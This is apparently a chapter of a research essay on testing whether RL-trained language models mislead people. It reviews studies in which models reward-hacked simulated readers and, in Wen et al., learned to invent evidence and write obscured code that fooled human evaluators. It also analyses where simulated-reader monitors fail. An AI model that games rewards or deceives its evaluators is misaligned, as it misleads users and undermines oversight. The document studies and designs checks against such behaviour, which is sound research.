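Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs that state how sure it is of its claims. They wanted these paragraphs to help readers make calibrated forecasts, so that answers to which readers assign a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. They measured this by grouping forecasts by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. The result, called expected calibration error, is 0 when calibration is perfect.

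Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, first read sample paragraphs and forecast the answers to trivia questions. The researchers then fine-tuned two smaller models to imitate it. One listed the answers that a paragraph offered, and the other gave each a probability. Together they served as the simulated reader. The reward was mainly the logarithm of the probability that this reader gave to the correct answer, with a KL penalty at a weight of 0.1. Afterwards, both Claude itself and people read the new paragraphs:

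| Policy | Calibration error, Claude reading | Calibration error, people reading |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to give correct answers | 0.367 | 0.404 |
| Fine-tuned to state its confidence | 0.166 | 0.163 |
| The same, then trained on the reader's forecasts | 0.108 | 0.116 |

Most of the improvement over the first row came from fine-tuning on examples that state confidence. The first policy doesn't hedge, so readers take its claims as certain and its calibration error equals its share of wrong answers. Training on the simulated reader's forecasts lowered the error by a further 0.058 with Claude as the reader and 0.047 with people. About four fifths of that gain carried over to people, although the 95% intervals for people overlap slightly.

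The human test resembled the simulated one more closely than a spot check should. The workers saw the correct answer and were told to interpret the paragraphs literally. Of 117 candidates, 15 passed two rounds of qualification. Band and colleagues later dropped five of these because their agreement with Claude had fallen sharply. That may have removed careless workers, but it could also have removed people who understood the paragraphs differently from Claude, and a spot check needs to detect those differences.

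The workers' readings of the final policy's confidence still differed somewhat from Claude's. The two sets of readings correlated at 0.626 over the full set, while the workers' readings correlated at 0.886 with each other in a small overlapping sample. The workers' correlation with Claude was 0.618 before reinforcement learning, so there is no sign that training reduced their agreement.

### Wrong answers that people accept

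In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) used a listener that accepts or rejects answers. A Mistral-7B model wrote ten replies to each of 10,000 trivia questions, and a Mistral-7B listener estimated how likely it was to accept each one. The listener could not ignore what it already knew when instructed to, so the researchers blanked out the answers and left only the surrounding wording. They then built about 14,000 preference pairs that favored right answers the listener accepted and wrong answers it rejected. They used DPO to train a speaker model on these pairs.

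Five crowdworkers then judged answers to 100 questions from the speaker before and after training. The researchers excluded items whose answer a worker already knew, which left 79 and 78:

| Answer and decision | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong, rejected | 10 | 24 |
| Right, accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right, rejected | 6 | 7 |

People accepted 76% of the wrong answers before training and 41% afterwards, while they accepted right answers about as often as before. Part of the drop may come from the speaker declining to answer. It declined 25% of questions in the automatic test, up from 1%. At that rate, about 20 of the 78 items would be refusals, enough to account for the 14 extra rejections. Admitting ignorance is still an honest improvement, but it doesn't show that people respond to subtler cues the way the listener does.

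Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also sorted 100 replies by hand without knowing which model had written them. The trained speaker hedged more when it was wrong and added more detail when it was right. It also became more authoritative, sometimes to the point of rudeness. For example, it claimed 100% confidence and added "Duh" when it answered that the attack on Pearl Harbor took place in December.

These gains may have carried over to people because the optimization was mild. LACIE's listener scored only replies that the original speaker had written in advance, and training ran for at most 250 steps. The listener never scored the trained speaker's replies during training, so a new phrase that fooled it would not have been rewarded. A trick already present in 1 of every 1,000 replies would have appeared in only about 100 of the original 100,000.

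Band and colleagues let the policy learn from the reader's scores on its new texts for 1,500 steps. But they used a KL penalty, and they kept whichever of the five highest-reward checkpoints had the lowest calibration error with Claude as the reader. A checkpoint that had exploited the small reader would probably have lost that comparison. They still had to deal with exploitation, and added a constant to the reward because it reduced reward hacking.

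Honesty was also easy to reward in that experiment because the policy could state a percentage, which the reader could copy, and people understand percentages in much the same way. A seller has no equally simple way to convey how noisy a street is at different hours.

### A gain that people did not notice

A newer experiment, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), had less encouraging results. The researchers trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users. One simulator was an off-the-shelf model prompted to act as a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on what people had written in real chatbot conversations. Judge models scored the conversations, and the scores were the reward.

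With the role-playing simulator, the assistant's score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The researchers then had 283 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side and choose the better response at each turn. The participants preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of the time.

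Suh and colleagues also tested the assistants with a held-out simulator, fine-tuned on other human conversations. The assistant trained on role-play scored 73.0 with this simulator and the untrained one scored 61.1, so more than half of the 20-point gain remained, even though people showed no preference. The held-out simulator correctly ranked the other assistant higher (82.8), but its scores would have overstated the benefit of role-play training. The comparison isn't exact, because the simulated conversations covered more topics than the human ones, and the scores seem to come from the same judges that supplied the reward.

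In one study, a larger role-playing model didn't produce a significantly better assistant on a benchmark of real requests, but a larger fine-tuned simulator did. If the same is true of simulated readers, fine-tuning a reader on people's answers about their beliefs would improve it more than adding parameters would. But the study measured which response people preferred in a writing task, and people can prefer a longer letter without learning anything true from it.

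### Human evaluators who became easier to fool

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a case in which training a model made people's judgments worse. In one task, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one specific to the task and one based on general preferences. The programming reward checked only whether the program passed the two simplest tests.

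They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students to judge whether the outputs were correct, with three minutes per answer and ten per program. The evaluators could consult the story or run the program. These are the changes from before training to after it:

| Task and reward | Outputs people approved of | Wrong outputs people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% to 65.1% |
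| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | +18.3 points |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. The reading model had learned to pick or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own simple tests.

Researchers who had planned to build on this work later found serious problems in its code. In the reading task, the training program cut each story to its first few hundred tokens. GPT-4o estimated that the remaining text was enough to answer only about one question in eight. The reward model received none of the story. A model trained this way can hardly learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing. In the programming task, the program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

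The critics repeated the reading experiment with the general reward, but supplied the full story, used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from about 50% to over 70%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text doesn't fully explain the original result. The critics did not repeat the human tests. The original team replied that a judge with little information is a realistic stand-in for a busy person, and that they had never explicitly rewarded the model for deceiving anyone.

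The size of the effect in the reading task is therefore doubtful. A deception reward also differs from this setup, because the seller has the facts and the program compares reported beliefs with the truth. A similar problem could still arise if the simulated reader never understood an honest explanation of some fact, because the seller would then have no honest way to earn the reward for that fact.

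Whatever caused the result, it shows why approval is a poor gold measure. If Wen and colleagues had asked only whether people accepted the outputs, training would have looked like a success. They saw the harm because they compared people's judgments with the correct answers.

### What to ask, and whom

People should report what they believe about the house, not whether the seller seems honest. For example, they could estimate how likely traffic or planes would be to wake them at night. Abdulhai and colleagues' annotators rated something closer to the seller's honesty. To avoid drawing attention to noise, the questionnaire can also ask about other facts and appear only after the message has left the screen.

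Payment affects the answers too. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues paid $9 for a correct judgment made with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence, they paid $4 and $2. Someone who thought a program had a 70% chance of being correct would expect to earn $6.60 by claiming certainty and $3.40 by honestly choosing 75%. The researchers warn that these confidence levels are not true probabilities. Comparing answers from before and after training is still useful because the payments did not change.

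Under a proper scoring rule, a participant expects to earn the most by reporting what she really believes. For example, she could receive $1 × (1 − (b − t)²), where b is her stated probability and t is 1 if the fact is true and 0 if not. If she believes 70%, she expects $0.79 for reporting 70% and $0.70 for claiming certainty. But a bonus for accuracy also encourages her to look up jargon that a real buyer would skip. A flat payment may be more realistic but lead to more careless answers.

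Participants shouldn't know the answer in advance, as many would for a question like whether exercise boosts energy. Excluding those who say they knew the answer, as in the LACIE test, is reasonable, but researchers should ask them whether they know it before they read the text, because a persuasive message may leave people feeling that they knew its claims all along.

The study also needs a group that reads nothing, because people have expectations about houses and streets. Suppose 200 people in each of four groups answer the question about noise, with these invented results:

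| What the group reads | Share who think the street is quiet |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% |
| "The street is loud at night" | 6% |
| Messages from the seller before training | 45% |
| Messages from the seller after training | 50% |

The trained seller's messages leave most people believing what they would have believed anyway, though a few learn the truth. Without the first group for comparison, one might conclude that the seller misleads half of its buyers. If the share of people with a false belief had risen to 70%, the messages would have been misleading people. The group that reads the plain statement shows how much a frank seller could achieve and how many wrong answers come from inattention. If the simulated reader reports a false belief in only 5% of the trained seller's conversations, it understates the human rate by 45 percentage points.

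Assigning people at random to separate groups takes more participants than questioning the same people before and after they read, but it avoids alerting them to the topic of noise beforehand. Once alerted, they would look for it in the message.

### Which texts to show

The sample should come from the policy that the team intends to use. Human answers about texts from an earlier checkpoint don't cover exploits that the policy learned later. A second sample from the middle of the run can help show when the problem began.

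A good sample has a random part and a part chosen because the training reader and a held-out reader disagree. Suppose the two disagree about noise in 800 of 10,000 conversations. The team shows people 100 of these and 100 of the others, and finds false beliefs in 60 of the first hundred and 10 of the second. Pooling the answers would give 35%, which is far too high because the sample contains so many disagreements. Weighting each part by its share of all conversations gives

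0.08 × 60% + 0.92 × 10% = 14%

A purely random sample of 200 would give a slightly more precise estimate of this rate, with a margin of error of about 4.8 points instead of 5.5. But it would include only about 28 misinformed people, compared with 70 in the mixed sample. The extra cases help show what the seller is doing and can be used to retrain the reader.

The team can't skip the conversations on which the readers agree. In this example, these conversations account for about 9 of the 14 points, because even a small error rate adds up in such a large group. An exploit that fools both readers can also be found only there. The sample should cover different kinds of buyer, since a policy can learn to mislead only those who seem gullible.

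### How many people

Suppose the seller's messages gave 10% of people a false belief before training and 20% after it. A study may miss this change by chance, or report a change where there is none. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

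where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The factor 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the 5% and 80% points of the bell curve.

| Shares to tell apart | People per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | about 60 |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 10% and 15% | about 680 |

These numbers assume that each person reads a different message. If ten people read each of 20 messages, their answers are not independent, since a confusing message will confuse several of them. With a correlation of 0.3 between answers about the same message, 200 answers give about as much information as 54 independent ones. Several readers per message are useful for retraining the simulated reader, but to estimate how often the seller misleads people, it's better to use more messages.

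A clean result can also be weak evidence that deception is rare. If 100 people each read a different random message and none ends up with a false belief, the true rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate a sample of 100 would be clean 5% of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 clean checks. An exploit that appears in 1 of every 1,000 messages would probably be absent from both samples.

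Testing more facts also creates more false alarms. With five independent facts and a 5% threshold for each, there is a 23% chance that at least one appears to get worse when none has. A team can choose the most important fact before it collects any data, or use a stricter threshold for each fact and recruit more people.

### Combining human answers with the reader's reports

The simulated reader can score every conversation at little cost, while people can read only a few. A prediction-powered estimate combines the two:

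estimated rate = reader's average over all texts + average of (human answer − reader's report) on the sample

Suppose the simulated reader reports a false belief about noise in 3% of 10,000 conversations. In a random sample of 200, 60 people hold the false belief, but the reader reports it in 6 cases. The average difference is 54/200, or 27 percentage points, so the estimated rate of false belief among people is 3% + 27% = 30%. Adding this difference corrects the reader's average error, however large, as long as the sample is random or correctly weighted.

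This can be more precise than human answers alone if the reader predicts them well. When the reader has scored very many texts, the remaining uncertainty depends on how much the human–reader difference varies from text to text. The next table shows how much 200 human answers are worth at three invented stages of training:

| Stage | People with a false belief | Reader reports | False beliefs missed (share of all texts) | False alarms (share of all texts) | Value of 200 human answers |
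|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% | 5% | 5% | 420 answers |
| Middle | 20% | 12% | 10% | 2% | 280 answers |
| Late | 30% | 3% | 29% | 2% | 180 answers |

At the start of training, the reader's reports more than double the value of the human sample. Late in training, they make the estimate slightly worse than human answers alone, because the reader gives almost the same report for every text and its few alarms are mostly wrong. Multiplying the reader's reports by a well-chosen weight in both terms prevents this loss. The values then become roughly 480, 300 and 200, so the reader adds practically nothing late in training.

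*Balanced Accuracy* (2025), on choosing metrics for model judges, cites a paper by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt on the limits of such savings. Its title includes the claim that "LLM as judge won't beat twice the data". This limit doesn't apply to every judge, since a perfect one would make human answers unnecessary, but for yes-or-no beliefs it holds under a simple condition. If false beliefs are in the minority and the reader is wrong at least as often as people hold them, the squared correlation between its reports and people's answers is at most one half. This excludes a reader so unreliable that reversing its reports would help. With the best weight, the human answers are worth 1/(1 − squared correlation) times their number, which is at most double.

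Training on a deception reward tends to create this condition. Once the policy has pushed reported false beliefs close to zero, nearly every false belief that people still hold is one the reader missed. The reader's error rate is then about as high as the rate the team wants to estimate, so the savings are smallest when the team most needs to know what people believe.

Another approach corrects the reader's average using its known error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a judge's true and false positive rates in the estimate. In its simplest form, such a correction is

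estimated rate = (r − f) / (t − f)

where r is the share of texts in which the reader reports a false belief, t is the share of actual false beliefs that it reports, and f is the share of true beliefs that it wrongly reports as false. At the start of the invented run, t is 25/30, or 83%, and f is 5/70, or 7%. Using these rates late in training, when r is 3%, gives about −5%, although 30% of people are misinformed.

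The error rates therefore have to come from the current policy's texts. Even then, the correction becomes unstable late in training, when t is 3.3% and f is 2.9%, because dividing by their small difference greatly magnifies sampling error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* also allows the error rates to differ between groups of outputs. That could help if the team already knew which messages contained the exploit, such as those with the airport clause.

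Even a simulated reader without quirks doesn't always greatly reduce the number of human answers needed. Suppose every message leaves 20% of people with a false belief, and who is misled depends only on how carefully each person reads. A simulated reader that estimated 20% for every message would be exactly right on average but couldn't predict any individual's answer, so the team would need as many people as before.

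### What a spot check can miss

Short texts are fairly cheap to check. Band and colleagues paid $0.85 per task, based on three minutes of work. At that rate, four groups of 200 people would cost $680 per checkpoint if each person read one message. Replacing the simulated reader with people would cost much more. Band and colleagues' training run used 512 paragraphs per step for 1,500 steps, so having one person read each paragraph would have cost about $650,000. Long conversations and specialist topics would cost more.

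Crowdworkers differ from typical buyers. The studies above selected people for skill or attention, and someone who expects questions reads more carefully than someone glancing at a phone. They may therefore notice the airport clause, so the test would underestimate how many buyers miss it. If they read literally, they would also find no claim about noise in the bakery answer, and the test would not detect what that answer leads buyers to infer. A time limit, or a task such as choosing which of three houses to visit, would make the reading more natural. Separate results for people who know little about houses would show whether that group is badly misled even when the average is acceptable.

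Some effects appear late. A buyer may understand the airport clause on Monday but by Friday remember only the bakery and the three children. Asking people again a week later would catch this, but some won't return, and those who do may be the more attentive ones. Long conversations can also reveal problems that a single message doesn't. When Suh and colleagues tested two assistants with the fine-tuned simulator, the one trained on role-play fell further behind as conversations went on.

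The hardest cases are those where people are fooled and nobody has the correct answer. An invented house comes with a list of facts, so a buyer who wrongly thinks the street is quiet counts as misinformed, however sure she is. There may be no such list when the policy is summarizing new research or defending a complicated program. People's answers then show what they believe but not whether it is true, and asking more people would only measure those beliefs more precisely. The team needs experts with enough time to establish the facts independently, preferably before they see the policy's argument.
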